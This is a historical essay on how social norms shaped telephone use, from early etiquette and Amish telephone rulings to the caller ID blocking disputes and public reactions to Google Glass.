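In 1901 the etiquette author Annie Randall White wrote that inviting an acquaintance to dinner by telephone was "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". By the 1920s Emily Post, the best-known authority on American manners, accepted both telephone invitations and the greeting "Hello". She explained that custom "has taken away all opprobrium from the message". This fits Bicchieri's account of norms, because so many hosts had telephoned their guests that a guest could hardly take it as an insult.

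The time of day mattered too, especially in households that ordered their food by telephone. In 1909, Rosanna Schuyler advised saving long conversations for the afternoon or evening (reprinted in Etiquipedia, 2016). A woman who chatted all morning might prevent the butcher from getting her order in time to deliver the meat for luncheon. Schuyler also advised against discussing personal affairs by telephone, because the operator, and sometimes other people, could hear everything.

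Those other people were often neighbours on the same party line. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, articles and letters in the *New Holland Clarion* in the summer of 1906 complained about people who listened in, courted or swore on the line. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, reports that local directories often printed rules to curb such behaviour. The complaints show that some people thought listening in was wrong and that plenty of others were doing it. Since an eavesdropper was usually silent and out of sight, neighbours could disapprove of eavesdropping without knowing whom to blame.

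The eleven rules in *Some Common Faults of Telephone Service and How to Avoid Them*, from the 1911 San Francisco directory, are mostly about efficiency. Subscribers were to look numbers up instead of guessing, say each figure separately, and be brief but courteous to operators. They were also to answer promptly, because "a ring means a friend calling you". None of the rules limits how long two subscribers may talk.

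Telephone companies used both persuasion and penalties to make callers polite. AT&T promoted a "Telephone Pledge" to be as courteous on the line as face to face. Futility Closet quotes Fischer's finding that companies cut off abusive customers and obtained laws under which profane callers could be fined or even jailed. Callers who stopped swearing at operators may have been following a social norm, or they may have been afraid of losing their telephones.

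### Who trained whom?

Historians disagree about whether users or companies determined what became normal. Fischer thinks users did. In his account, companies misunderstood what the telephone was for, and users ignored the companies' view. He argues in his 1990 article that consumers alone made the telephone a way to socialize. In terms of the social construction of technology (SCOT), one group's interpretation of the telephone prevailed, though nobody had to redesign it.

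*Disciplining Telephone Users*, a paper for the Business History Conference, gives the companies more credit, saying they trained the public through advertisements, printed instructions and corrections from operators. Many people flouted the rules, but by the 1920s Americans answered promptly, followed a standard script and generally used the telephone efficiently. The paper also criticizes Fischer for treating this training as etiquette. It argues that the companies were promoting a view of conversation itself, in which the best communication was fast, cheap and under the individual's control.

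These readings are mostly about different behaviour, so they conflict less than they seem to. The companies' rules on how to make a call usually served the caller's interests too. Anyone who mumbled a number was likely to get the wrong house, so even people who did not care what others thought had a reason to speak clearly. It is therefore hard to tell how much the training achieved, since people would have learned a good deal from wrong numbers and missed calls. But companies and callers wanted different things when it came to how long to talk and about what, and there the callers largely won.

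People who used the telephone to chat had help in making the practice acceptable. Independent companies sold them cheap service and encouraged them to gossip, and regulators in two states refused to let companies charge extra for each call. If callers had paid by the minute, a farmer's wife might have kept her conversations short to save money, even if nobody disapproved of them.

### A telephone at the end of the lane

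Two religious communities in Lancaster County, the Old Order Amish and the Old Order Mennonites, debated whether to have the telephone at all. They were German-speaking farmers who wore plain clothes and travelled by horse and buggy. Telephone service was all around them. According to Umble, people in the county founded fourteen telephone companies between 1898 and 1912, and the organizers included Mennonites from more liberal churches and at least one Old Order Mennonite. Some farmers used their barbed-wire fences as telephone lines.

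Advertisers told the rest of the county that a telephone would improve a family's standing. One company promised "a social distinction in the country", and a Bell advertisement said, "The old order of things has passed." Old Order people understood the telephone's practical benefits, but a tract that circulated among them called it "a sinful network" because it spread worldly knowledge.

Their objection came from *Gelassenheit*, the ideal of yielding to the will of God, the church and one's elders. They expressed their faith through a way of life more than through doctrines, and they spent much of that life worshipping, working and visiting in one another's homes. New members promised to obey the *Ordnung*, the church's code of conduct, and the church could excommunicate and shun those who broke the promise. Leaders and members discussed each new thing until they agreed, then added their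 position to the code. Umble explains that the telephone threatened to replace face-to-face conversation and to turn people's attention from the home to the outside world.

Old Order Mennonites under Bishop Jonas Martin reached a compromise on the telephone. By 1906 some of them had telephones at home and owned shares in telephone companies, according to *Shunning The Telephone* in Invention & Technology. Martin preached against owning telephones, and in August 1905 he forbade members to hold the shares, but he did not order them to give up their telephones. Then the oldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split in the church. Under the 1907 ruling, "they that want to telephone can go and telephone and pay for it", but the clergy could not have one. Mennonite leaders in Ontario limited telephones to businesses, while groups in Ohio and Indiana suffered a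 major division.

According to an Old Order Amish man's written account, some Amish families already had telephones when a woman on a party line picked up her receiver and heard two others discussing her. The resulting quarrel reached the church, where the bishops and ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like this, they had better not have them. Some members gave theirs up and others refused. The man dated these events to about 1910, while Woodslane's summary of Umble's earlier book, *Holding the Line* (1996), states that the Amish had banned the telephone from their homes by 1909.

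About a fifth of the church's members left in the Amish division of 1910. Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a principal cause, but the group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, attribute the split more to their unwillingness to shun outcasts. One Old Order man also supposed that there were other issues besides the telephone. We therefore can't conclude from the split that a fifth of the church valued the telephone above membership. The type of line also mattered, because a third woman could not have overheard the call on a private line.

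The Amish continued to use telephones. LancasterHistory describes "community phones", kept in a shanty at the end of a farm lane or in a barn but never in the house, as a compromise with the demands of business. Invention & Technology describes the shared telephones as for emergencies only, so the permitted uses have probably varied. Some of today's phone huts contain answering machines. According to Amish America's *Not An Outhouse*, a caller dials an extension and leaves a message, and the Amish friend calls back later.

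Keeping the telephone in a hut solves several of the problems that worried Amish leaders. The hut takes effort to reach, so people are less tempted to make idle calls, and the telephone cannot interrupt a family meal. By restricting where people could telephone rather than banning calls altogether, the church did much of the domestication that families usually do for themselves.

A century later, some Amish ministers used the same approach with mobile phones. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement where about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed to stay in touch. Many members had already bought cell phones. Ministers feared that private text messages would lead to affairs and smartphones to pornography. The alternative was the "black-box phone", an ordinary landline phone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular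 network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter.

The makers of the black-box phone made it bulky so that it would work in a vehicle but be a nuisance to carry. It cannot send texts or reach the Internet. A crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. These features, which most phone designers would consider serious faults, let workmates keep an eye on one another.

Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church forbade it, including a minister who had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as evidence that members have room to use their own judgement, not that they are exploiting loopholes. Either way, these cases suggest that an official rule is a poor guide to what people do, even in a community with severe penalties for disobedience.

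### When households gave up the telephone

Outside these churches, there is much less evidence that norms determined who had a telephone. The fall in household telephones after 1929 is a useful test of whether disapproval was a cause, because many people gave up a telephone they already had.

The share of US households with a telephone fell by about a quarter, from 41.6 per cent in 1929 to 31.3 per cent in 1933, according to the US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). Hagley's *By 1930, almost 41% of American housing units featured a telephone* reports that more than 2.5 million households had cancelled their service by then. Talking on the telephone had not become less respectable in those four years, and AT&T had, if anything, just become friendlier to conversation.

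Money is a much better explanation. Purple Motes' *calls per phone grew across the Great Depression* reports that gross domestic product fell by 39 per cent between 1927 and 1932 and urban prices by 21 per cent. Regulated telephone rates tended to stay the same, so the telephone almost certainly became relatively more expensive. Over the same period, calls per telephone rose by 1 per cent. People who kept their telephones were evidently not shy about using them, though the households that cancelled may have been the ones that called least, which alone would have raised the average.

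Figures for farms complicate this explanation. They come from *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*, a table in the 1959 farm census.

| Year | Households with a telephone | Farms with a telephone | Households with a radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35.0% | 38.7% | not available |
| 1930 | 40.9% | 34.0% | 39% |
| 1940 | 36.9% | 25.0% | 73% |

Farmers were giving up telephones in the 1920s, while the national share of homes with telephones was still growing, so the Depression cannot be the only cause of the decline on farms. Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987) calculates that a million fewer farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had one lost it. Worsening service was one likely reason. The University of Michigan's Ford School notes that much of the rural network dated from before the First World War and was deteriorating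 by the 1930s.

*Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (Indiana Public Media, 2013) reports that two-thirds of Indiana farmhouses had telephone service in 1920, 45 per cent in 1940 and 66 per cent in 1948. Disapproval would explain these figures only if Indiana farmers had turned against the telephone and then back to it within a generation, and nothing in the record suggests they did.

Radio spread rapidly through the 1930s, which means many families could still afford a new device. But unlike a telephone, a radio didn't come with a monthly bill.

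Regional differences in telephone adoption also suggest causes other than social norms. In 1920, 86 per cent of farms in Iowa had a telephone, compared with 10 per cent in Mississippi. The historian Robert MacDougall compares Indiana, which had one telephone for every twelve people by 1905, with Ontario, which had one for every ninety. MacDougall's *The People's Telephone and the Internet Today* argues that the farmers were much the same and that local bylaws, regulation, patent suits and company strategy made the difference, although experts at the time concluded that Ontario's farmers did not want telephones and Indiana's did. Fischer's review of MacDougall's book disputes part of this, arguing that the American Midwest had so many telephones because it had so many affluent farmers. Neither MacDougall nor Fischer attributes Ontario's low adoption to fear of social disapproval.

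Disapproval of chatting may still have slowed the telephone's spread. Page believed in 1928 that AT&T had served businesses well but people's comfort at home poorly, and he partly blamed the company's attitude. But the share of households with a telephone rose throughout the 1920s, before the new policy could have had much effect. The Depression began so soon after his speech that it is impossible to tell from the figures what encouraging conversation would have achieved in normal times.

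Norms therefore seem to have influenced how Americans used the telephone and where they kept it much more than whether they had one. The clearest exception was in Lancaster County. Old Order Amish and Old Order Mennonite farmers there had access to the same telephone companies, and leaders in both churches distrusted the telephone. But after 1910 a Mennonite layman could have one in his kitchen, while his Amish neighbour had to walk to the end of the lane to make a call.

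## Why did people stop objecting to caller ID?

For about a century, people answering a telephone in the United States usually didn't know who was calling until the caller spoke. Etiquette writers asked callers to begin by giving their names, but callers could ignore the advice. Caller ID showed the caller's number before anyone picked up. It went on sale in New Jersey in 1987, and in 1990 opponents persuaded a Pennsylvania court that it was illegal. By 2005 more than half of American homes had it.

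Lee (1993), in *U.S. Telecommunications Privacy Policy and Caller ID*, explains how the service worked. Telephone companies were installing a signalling system that carried information about a call on a separate channel from the conversation. When somebody dialled, their exchange sent their number to the recipient's exchange. If the recipient subscribed to caller ID, that exchange passed the number down the line between the first and second rings. Subscribers bought a display unit for $60 to $80 and paid another $6 to $10 a month. The system sent callers' numbers without callers having to buy or do anything.

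### Both sides wanted privacy

Supporters and opponents of caller ID both said they were defending privacy. Subscribers wanted to know who was calling before letting that person interrupt them at home, while opponents wanted to make calls without revealing their numbers.

*The Great Caller ID Debate* (Prodromou, 1990) records a forum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 1990, where two speakers debated these positions. James Katz, a sociologist at Bellcore, the research company that had developed caller ID for the regional Bell companies, argued that a call is a reciprocal relationship in which the caller had always had the advantage. He quoted the etiquette columnist Miss Manners, who thought anyone seeking admission to another person's home, "even electronically", should expect to identify himself.

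Francis Collins, an engineer who ran CCL Corporation, replied that telephone users had enjoyed anonymity for a hundred years. He thought the telephone companies were taking it away and then offering to return part of it. He also pointed out that caller ID identifies a line, not a person, so the owner of a telephone might be blamed for a guest's call. A sociologist in the audience objected to Katz's appeal to etiquette because manners govern social conversation, and many of the calls were commercial.

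Caller ID was much riskier for some people than for others. A woman who called her husband from a domestic violence shelter might reveal where she was, as might a staff member who called him from home. Undercover police officers faced a similar danger. People might also avoid calling an AIDS hotline if they thought the person answering could see their number. About 27 per cent of telephone customers nationwide had unlisted or unpublished numbers, according to Lee, and a single call could reveal the number they had paid to keep private.

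People who received obscene or threatening calls supported caller ID. In a Bell Atlantic survey of caller ID customers, which Lee cites, 73 per cent said they had chosen the service to combat abusive calls. Both sides also cited telemarketing. Subscribers hoped to avoid sales calls, but opponents feared that businesses would record the numbers of people who rang them and sell the lists.

The two camps overlapped, because everyone with a telephone both makes and receives calls. Lee reports that most caller ID subscribers had unlisted numbers. They evidently wanted to see other people's numbers while keeping their own from strangers.

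Outright opponents were a minority from early on. In a 1990 Harris poll, 27 per cent of the public wanted to outlaw caller ID and 23 per cent wanted no limits on it. The largest group, 48 per cent, wanted callers to be able to block their numbers. Much of the later dispute was about how blocking should work and who should have it.

### Was it wiretapping?

Regulators in New Jersey, Virginia, West Virginia and Tennessee approved caller ID with few or no objections, and at first they did not require phone companies to let callers block the display of their numbers. But in Pennsylvania, an administrative law judge advised in September 1989 that caller ID was lawful only if any customer could block their number when making a call. The state's utility commission rejected this advice in November and approved the service with blocking for only a few groups, including domestic violence agencies,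 the police and people the police certified as at risk. The state's consumer advocate, the American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition against domestic violence were among those who challenged the decision in court.

Judge Smith's opinion of 30 May 1990 (Smith (1990), in *Barasch v. Public Utility Com'n*) was based on Pennsylvania's wiretap law. The law prohibited using a "trap and trace device" without a court order unless the user of the service consented. Such a device captures the number a call comes from. Bell of Pennsylvania argued that the user was the subscriber, who had consented by buying caller ID. The court answered that callers use the telephone network too, and that Pennsylvania generally required everyone on a call to consent to an interception.

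The court also refused to treat blocking as a solution, because some callers would not know about it, some would forget to use it in an emergency, and some could not afford it if the company charged a fee. Bell had suggested that people who wanted anonymity could use a payphone for 25 cents or pay $1.20 for an operator's help, a suggestion that the court said "rises to absurdity".

The majority found that caller ID also violated constitutional rights to privacy. But in March 1992, the state supreme court upheld the ban under the wiretap law and did not decide the constitutional question (Papadakos, 1992, *Barasch v. Bell Telephone Co*). South Carolina's courts had meanwhile found that caller ID violated neither the constitution nor that state's wiretap law.

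A legislature can amend a wiretap law much more easily than a constitution. Texas regulators had also concluded that caller ID was illegal wiretapping, and in 1993 the Texas legislature changed the law to allow it with blocking. By August 1996 caller ID was on sale in Pennsylvania too, and Bell Atlantic told customers there how to block their numbers free of charge in *Know How to Protect Your Privacy When You Call* (1996). Pennsylvanians could not buy caller ID in the early 1990s, so the lack of sales there is not evidence that they disliked it.

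Public comment was not a reliable guide to opinion either. *State Perspectives* (Worthy, 1990), a survey of how the states were handling the dispute, mentions that North Carolina's attorney general asked regulators to investigate an allegation that Southern Bell had tried to submit fictitious letters supporting the service. Worthy chaired the regulator in Washington, D.C., which thought the main issue was who should control the number. The recipient would control it if there were no blocking, and the caller would if every call were blocked. The regulator chose a compromise that let callers hide their numbers one call at a time.

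The local telephone company protested that blocking would make caller ID useless. Worthy's commission thought this was an exaggeration, because the display would show a "P" for a blocked call and the subscriber could treat that as a warning. The company then proposed that callers go through an operator and pay 45 cents each time they hid their number.

Senator Herbert Kohl and others in Congress introduced bills in 1990, 1991 and 1993 that would have allowed caller ID nationwide but required that callers be able to block their numbers. Kohl argued that callers would not hide their numbers from friends and colleagues, and that nobody had to answer a blocked call. He compared ignoring such a call to refusing to open the door to a visitor who covers the peephole with a finger. None of the bills had passed when Lee's article appeared in late 1993. Many telephone companies opposed them and wanted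 to leave the matter to the states.

### What happens to people who do nothing?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls between states, settled the question instead. The government's Supreme Court brief of April 1996 (Days, Kennard and colleagues, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*) explains the two kinds of blocking. With per-call blocking, the caller's number appears unless the caller dials *67 first. With per-line blocking, the number stays hidden on every call from that telephone unless the caller dials *82 first.

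The FCC required separate codes for hiding and revealing a number so that callers would not reveal theirs by mistake, a reason given in its *Rules and Policies Regarding Calling Number Identification Service* (1997). Nevada's regulators had considered using *67 for both, with its effect depending on the line's usual setting. A caller who did not know that a line was already blocked might then dial *67 to hide the number and reveal it instead.

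In its first order, in March 1994, the FCC rejected per-line blocking for calls between states as too great a burden on recipients. It reversed this decision in May 1995 and let customers choose per-line or per-call blocking. But the FCC and California disagreed about the default setting for customers who made no choice.

The California Public Utilities Commission (1992) decided that people with unlisted numbers would get per-line blocking unless they asked for something else, and that other customers would get per-call blocking. It wanted callers to reveal their numbers only with informed consent. It also reasoned that people who paid every month to keep a number private would probably want it to stay private when they made a call.

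The FCC replied that California had no evidence that people with unlisted numbers wanted to hide them from the people they called. They might keep a number out of the directory to avoid unwanted calls, but not mind showing it to someone they chose to call. The FCC thought the recipient should see the number unless the caller had deliberately hidden it.

California's rule and the FCC's rule gave people the same right to hide their numbers at no charge, but the default could make a large difference if many people never made a choice. Suppose that 50 of 100 households have unlisted numbers, roughly California's proportion in 1996, and none of the 100 responds to the telephone company's letters. California's rule would hide the numbers of the 50 unlisted households, while the FCC's rule would show all 100 numbers except on calls where the caller dialed *67.

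California's telephone companies disliked the state's default, so they asked the regulators to reconsider it and did not launch caller ID. The FCC overruled the state in 1995, partly because companies could not yet apply one setting to local calls and another to interstate calls from the same line. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in January 1996. By then, companies in 47 states and the District of Columbia offered some form of caller ID (Alarcon, 1996, *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission*).

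The groups with the most at stake did not get everything they asked for. Advocates for victims of domestic violence wanted blocking on payphones, which people in shelters might use. The FBI said this would hamper its investigations, and payphone operators estimated it would cost them $25 million to $30 million. In 1997 the FCC decided not to require blocking on payphones.

### Half of California

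California's regulators had lost the argument over the default, but they could still require companies to explain the choice. From March 1996 the companies advertised on radio and television, took out full-page newspaper advertisements and enclosed leaflets with telephone bills. They provided information in 21 languages. *Caller ID* (Givens, 1996) reports that 74 per cent of Californians surveyed after three months knew about caller ID, and 67 per cent knew that they could block their number.

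So many people called to choose a setting that Pacific Bell and GTE, the main local companies, had to hire more staff. Regulators let them postpone the June launch while they caught up. Pacific Bell also sent letters wrongly telling many customers who had asked for per-line blocking (called Complete Blocking in California) that they had chosen the weaker option.

Before the launch, Givens's unofficial sources predicted that about half of California's households would probably choose Complete Blocking. Givens directed the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group that approved of the campaign. If the forecast was even roughly right, it undermines the FCC's guess about what people with unlisted numbers wanted. Households had to ask for Complete Blocking because the FCC had forbidden the state to provide it automatically.

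The campaign also provoked a new complaint. Businesses with toll-free 800 numbers received callers' numbers through a separate system that blocking did not affect. Most customers had never heard of this system, and many who learned about it from the campaign were outraged. They had not complained earlier because they had not known about it, which is a reason to be careful about treating a lack of protest as consent.

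Caller ID sold more slowly in California than elsewhere. The encyclopedia entry *Telephone Caller Identification (Caller ID)* reports that by 2001, 43 per cent of American homes had it but only about a quarter of Californians used it. It also reports that the companies had to spend $34 million on advertising, and it attributes the state's slow start to concern about privacy. But Californians had also had much less time to buy the service, and a display is less useful where many callers hide their numbers.

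Free blocking did not ruin the caller ID business elsewhere, despite the companies' warnings. NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and most of New England, offered both kinds of blocking for free and had about 750,000 caller ID customers by March 1996 (NYNEX, 1996).

These sales show what recipients wanted, but they are little evidence of how callers felt, since callers could not stop anyone from buying a display. Later figures are even harder to interpret because many telephone contracts came to include caller ID as standard, so people no longer had to decide whether to get it.

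### When showing a number was not enough

Before caller ID, no call came with a number, so nobody could infer anything from a missing one. Once most calls did, a missing number usually meant that someone had chosen to hide it. In 1990, Worthy was already describing the "P" on the display as a possible sign of harassment. Nevada's regulators told their telephone company to look into whether subscribers could send blocked calls to a recorded message or a voice mailbox. Katz suggested letting recipients refuse blocked calls altogether.

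Hiding a number can become more suspicious even if nobody's attitude to privacy changes. A household might receive 100 calls, including 10 unwanted ones whose callers all hide their numbers. If 45 of the 90 welcome callers also hide theirs, 10 of the 55 hidden calls are unwanted, or 18 per cent. If only 5 welcome callers do so, 10 of the 15 hidden calls are unwanted, or 67 per cent. It makes sense to answer hidden calls in the first case and to be wary of them in the second. Under the FCC's default, welcome callers with no strong opinion showed their numbers, so the rule probably made it harder for callers with a good reason to hide theirs to get an answer.

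Recipients have since become wary of visible numbers too. The Pew Research Center found in July 2020 that only 19 per cent of Americans generally answered cellphone calls from unknown numbers. YouGov's *Would you or would you not typically answer your phone* (2025) surveyed 6,315 adults in Britain, of whom 69 per cent said they typically would not answer such a call and 28 per cent said they would. A separate YouGov survey of 18 national markets found that 26 per cent of people never answered calls from unknown numbers and another 42 per cent answered them "not often".

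These surveys mostly cover numbers that people do not recognize, a broader category than hidden ones. A plumber whose number is visible may still get no answer. In a US survey that Information Security Buzz describes, 66 per cent of people said they had missed an important call because they screened unknown numbers.

Automated calls are an obvious reason for this caution. The call-filtering company Hiya estimated that robocalls to US numbers rose from 18 billion in 2017 to 26.3 billion in 2018, according to Shenandoah Country Q102's *STUDY: Most People Don't Answer the Phone Anymore* (2019). In February 2026 alone, Americans received just over 3.8 billion. Cloud Communications' *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026) reports that about 58 per cent of these were telemarketing or scams and the rest were payment reminders and other notifications.

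Callers can also make a false number appear on the display, which is called spoofing. After spending the 1990s deciding when callers could hide their numbers, regulators now had to stop them from faking numbers. TMCnet's *Majority of the Public Do Not Answer Unknown Calls* mentions the main American defence, a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature to the call to vouch for the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The FCC required large companies to use the system on the Internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. A valid signature confirms only that the caller is entitled to use the number, so sales calls from genuine numbers can still pass the check.

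A rule that callers ought to identify themselves is a better candidate for a social norm in Bicchieri's sense than the practice of ignoring strangers' calls. Someone who ignores those calls to avoid scams would do so whatever other people did. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* reports that consumers want businesses to identify themselves on the display, though Hiya has a commercial interest in that finding. Surveys of what people do when the telephone rings cannot show whether they think less of a friend who hides a number, or believe that others would.

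### What the timing rules out

Free blocking, growing familiarity and the rise of unwanted calls could each explain why the objections faded. The dates count most clearly against a surge in robocalls as the original cause, because caller ID was available in nearly every state by early 1996 and in 43 per cent of homes by 2001, long before the increase that Hiya measured in 2018. The Bell Atlantic survey shows that obscene calls and sales calls helped to sell caller ID at first. But the later rise in automated calls explains much better why people stopped answering strangers than why they accepted the display.

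It is harder to test whether familiarity reduced objections. Lee predicted in 1993 that the public would adapt, and people plausibly worried less after living with caller ID for a few years. In Maryland, though, privacy concerns grew after the service began in October 1989, and regulators ordered free per-call blocking about a year later. In New Jersey, six years of caller ID had not satisfied privacy advocates by 1993, when they reached a deal with the telephone company over blocking.

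Familiarity with caller ID also doesn't explain very well why people ignore unknown numbers. Pew found that Americans aged 18 to 29 were more likely than older people to answer them, although the youngest adults had grown up with caller ID. They may have had other reasons to answer, such as waiting to hear about a job.

Free blocking is most convincing as an explanation of how the public dispute ended. The largest group in the Harris poll had asked for blocking, and regulators in one state after another approved caller ID on that condition. Blocking also let people who still objected withhold their numbers, while passers-by in view of someone's camera glasses have no such option. It helped to bring about what scholars of the social construction of technology call closure, the end of a dispute, without requiring everyone to agree. If half of California's households did choose Complete Blocking,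 they still minded showing their numbers even though they had stopped fighting the service.

Several states allowed caller ID without blocking, so blocking was not necessary for the service to get started. It is impossible to tell whether those states would have gone on accepting it, because the FCC made free blocking a national rule while caller ID was still spreading. From then on, people across the country were gaining experience of caller ID and the right to opt out of it at the same time. In 1990, when the rules still differed, Katz urged researchers to use the states as laboratories. Collins replied that New Jersey's results were already hard to interpret, because the telephone company had introduced several other new services along with caller ID.

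## Did social disapproval end Google Glass?

People objected to other people's cameras long before Google Glass, and they have never had a remedy as simple as the one for caller ID, which let Americans hide their numbers. After the hand-held Kodak went on sale in 1888, amateurs began taking photographs where nobody expected a camera. Hong's *Considering Privacy Issues in the Context of Google Glass* quotes a history of the craze that describes the "camera fiend", who prowled beach resorts to photograph women bathing. One resort posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and the Washington Monument also banned them for a time. The *Hartford Courant* warned that "the sedate citizen can't indulge in any hilariousness" without risking that someone would pass his photograph around.

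In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article defending "the right to be let alone", partly in response to cameras that could take a picture within seconds. Lawyers still cite the article, but it didn't stop amateur photography, and neither did the complaints or the bans. Bracy's *Putting Google Glass on Ann Landers* mentions one explanation from the policy researcher Adam Thierer, that people adjusted to cameras partly by buying their own. By contrast, few of the people who complained about Google Glass ever owned a pair.

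### Eight thousand Explorers

Glass was a light frame with a camera and a tiny display near one eye. Wearers could say "OK, Glass" and then tell it to take a picture, give directions or send a message. A vibrating pad beside the ear played its replies, which were almost inaudible to anyone else. Google announced Glass in April 2012 and took orders from software developers that June. In early 2013 it ran a contest on social media and invited about 8,000 winners, whom it called Explorers, to buy a pair for $1,500. They had to collect their glasses in Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco, where Google's staff fitted the frames and taught them how to use the device.

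Objections started before most Americans could have met an Explorer. By May 2013, a month after the first deliveries, some businesses had announced that customers could not wear Glass on their premises, according to YouGov's *Americans pass on Google Glass* (2013). In June, Connecticut's attorney general asked Google for a meeting about the privacy of users and non-users. Members of Congress asked Google whether non-users could opt out of Glass collecting their personal information. People began calling wearers "Glassholes", especially those who paid more attention to the display than to their companions.

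Some businesses gave reasons for banning Glass that would have applied even if people had approved of wearing it. Las Vegas casinos cited state rules against recording devices near gambling. In October 2014, film studios and cinema owners announced that they would treat Glass like any other video camera, since a wearer could copy the film.

The best-known confrontation took place in February 2014 at Molotov's, a bar in San Francisco. Sarah Slocum, a technology writer, said that "Google Glass haters" attacked her verbally and physically, and that one of them snatched the glasses off her face. She got them back. Witnesses suggested that customers were upset because she might have been recording them.

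Noble and Roberts, in *Through Google-Colored Glass(es)*, link such hostility to resentment of Google in San Francisco, where landlords were evicting tenants from rent-controlled buildings to profit from the technology boom. Private buses took Google's employees to work, and one study found that rents near the stops rose 20 per cent while the average rent rose 5 per cent. In this setting, Noble and Roberts write, people also saw Glass wearers as "Classholes". This is a plausible account of San Francisco, but it cannot explain much of the dislike in places without Google buses. It also implies that some people objected more to the kind of person they expected to wear Glass than to its camera.

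Google published five dos and four don'ts for Explorers at about the same time. It told them to ask permission before involving other people, not to stare into the display for long periods and not to "get snappy" when strangers asked questions. It also advised against reading *War and Peace* on Glass, or wearing it for bull-riding or cage-fighting. In *Oh Glassholes, what have you done?*, the sociologist Tim Dant inferred that Google must have been hearing about misuse. That seems likely, but the list doesn't show how often wearers misbehaved.

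In April 2014 Google briefly opened sales to the American public and reported that its limited stock had sold out in a day. It resumed sales in May and began selling Glass in Britain in June for £1,000. In January 2015 it ended sales to consumers. Google called the Explorer version an "open beta" (a public test) and said that the Glass team had outgrown its research laboratory (WGBH's *Public sales of Google Glass to end later this month* (2015)). It later developed an edition for workplaces.

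### What bystanders thought

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno took an imitation of Google Glass into eight Seattle cafés while the first Explorers were getting used to the real device. One researcher sat working in video glasses with a dummy camera attached. A colleague sat elsewhere in the café and afterwards interviewed other customers, 31 in all over 12 sessions. They looked for customers who had reacted to the glasses or had probably seen them, but 11 of the 31 had not particularly noticed them.

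Of the 31 people, 16 were indifferent to being near glasses that could record, 12 disliked the idea and one liked it. A few had mixed feelings. Ten thought recording with glasses was similar to recording with a phone, and some said they already expected cameras to film them in public. Eight thought recording with glasses was different. About half of the 31 mentioned that glasses made recording harder to notice. One student said it was obvious when somebody was recording with a phone, but with glasses she would wonder whether they were recording her conversation, and she asked whether the device blinked.

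Some people's reactions depended on who was wearing the glasses. A retired marine biologist said he would size up the wearer and wouldn't mind if the man didn't look like a pervert. Others worried instead about how recordings might be used. A foster parent feared that someone might identify her foster children in a video, and a social services worker feared that violent men might use recordings to find their former partners.

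Seventeen of the 31 customers wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, though some doubted that this was practical. A teacher who wanted to be asked did not think there was any etiquette for it. Her answer suggests that a social norm in Bicchieri's sense had not yet formed. Some customers wanted wearers to ask but had little confidence that they would.

The numbers are only a rough guide. Seattle has many technology companies, and the researchers did not approach people who were absorbed in their laptops or in conversation. People might also react differently in a gym or a playground.

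Koelle and colleagues (2015) compared smart glasses, which they called data glasses, with phones, first in a focus group of seven people and then in a study of 38. Participants were generally more critical of the glasses than of phones, and their views varied with what the wearer was using the glasses for. Phones have cameras too, so a general dislike of portable cameras would not explain why participants were more critical of the glasses.

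National polls found more discomfort than the café interviews did. In May 2013, 54 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they were uncomfortable with the idea of interacting with someone wearing Glass, while 28 per cent were comfortable. Among men, 35 per cent were comfortable, compared with 21 per cent of women. But YouGov asked people to imagine talking to a wearer, while the customers in Seattle had only shared a room with one. Hong cites research from 2000 suggesting that such imagined reactions are unreliable. Before getting their first mobile phones, many people said they were annoyed by others who chatted on them in restaurants, but a few weeks later many of them were doing it too.

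### Seventy-two per cent of what?

In early 2014 the market research firm Toluna surveyed 1,000 Americans about Glass. Writers have repeated one of its figures, 72 per cent, ever since, but they disagree about what it measured. Ubergizmo's *72 percent of people surveyed against Google Glass due to privacy* (2014) reports that 72 per cent were unwilling to wear Glass in public. Infopackets' *Is Google Glass a Threat to Privacy and Safety?* treats the survey as a sign that Glass threatens privacy and safety. The Benton Institute's *74% of Americans Won't Wear Google Glass Because of Privacy Worries* gives 72 per cent, not 74, in its text and attributes the figure to concerns about safety as well as privacy. Noble and Roberts write that 72 per cent of the public "hated" Glass.

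Toluna's press release about a parallel survey of 500 Australians, reprinted in B&T's *Google Glass* (2014), is more carefully worded. It reports separately that 71 per cent were concerned about some aspect of their privacy in connection with Glass and that 41 per cent would consider buying a pair. Those figures add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent must have been both concerned about privacy and open to buying Glass.

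The same release reports that 28 per cent of Americans would consider buying Glass, which leaves 72 per cent who would not or were undecided. The famous figure could therefore be either the share of Americans with any privacy concern, like the 71 per cent in Australia, or the share who were not interested in buying Glass, including people who just thought it was too expensive. Neither share measures hatred of Glass or disapproval of the people who wore it.

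Specific worries were less common. About two in five Americans in the survey mentioned concerns such as hackers getting private data, people recording them without their knowledge, or private actions becoming public. Hacking is mainly a risk to the owner, who might refuse to buy Glass because of it regardless of what others think.

### Who took the risk?

Hong, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whose research Google had partly funded, tried to explain why Glass attracted so much bad press. He started from an observation by Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher, that software for group work tends to fail if the people who do the extra work are not the ones who benefit. Hong applied this to privacy, arguing that a technology is likely to fail when the people who bear the privacy risks do not benefit in proportion to the risks they perceive.

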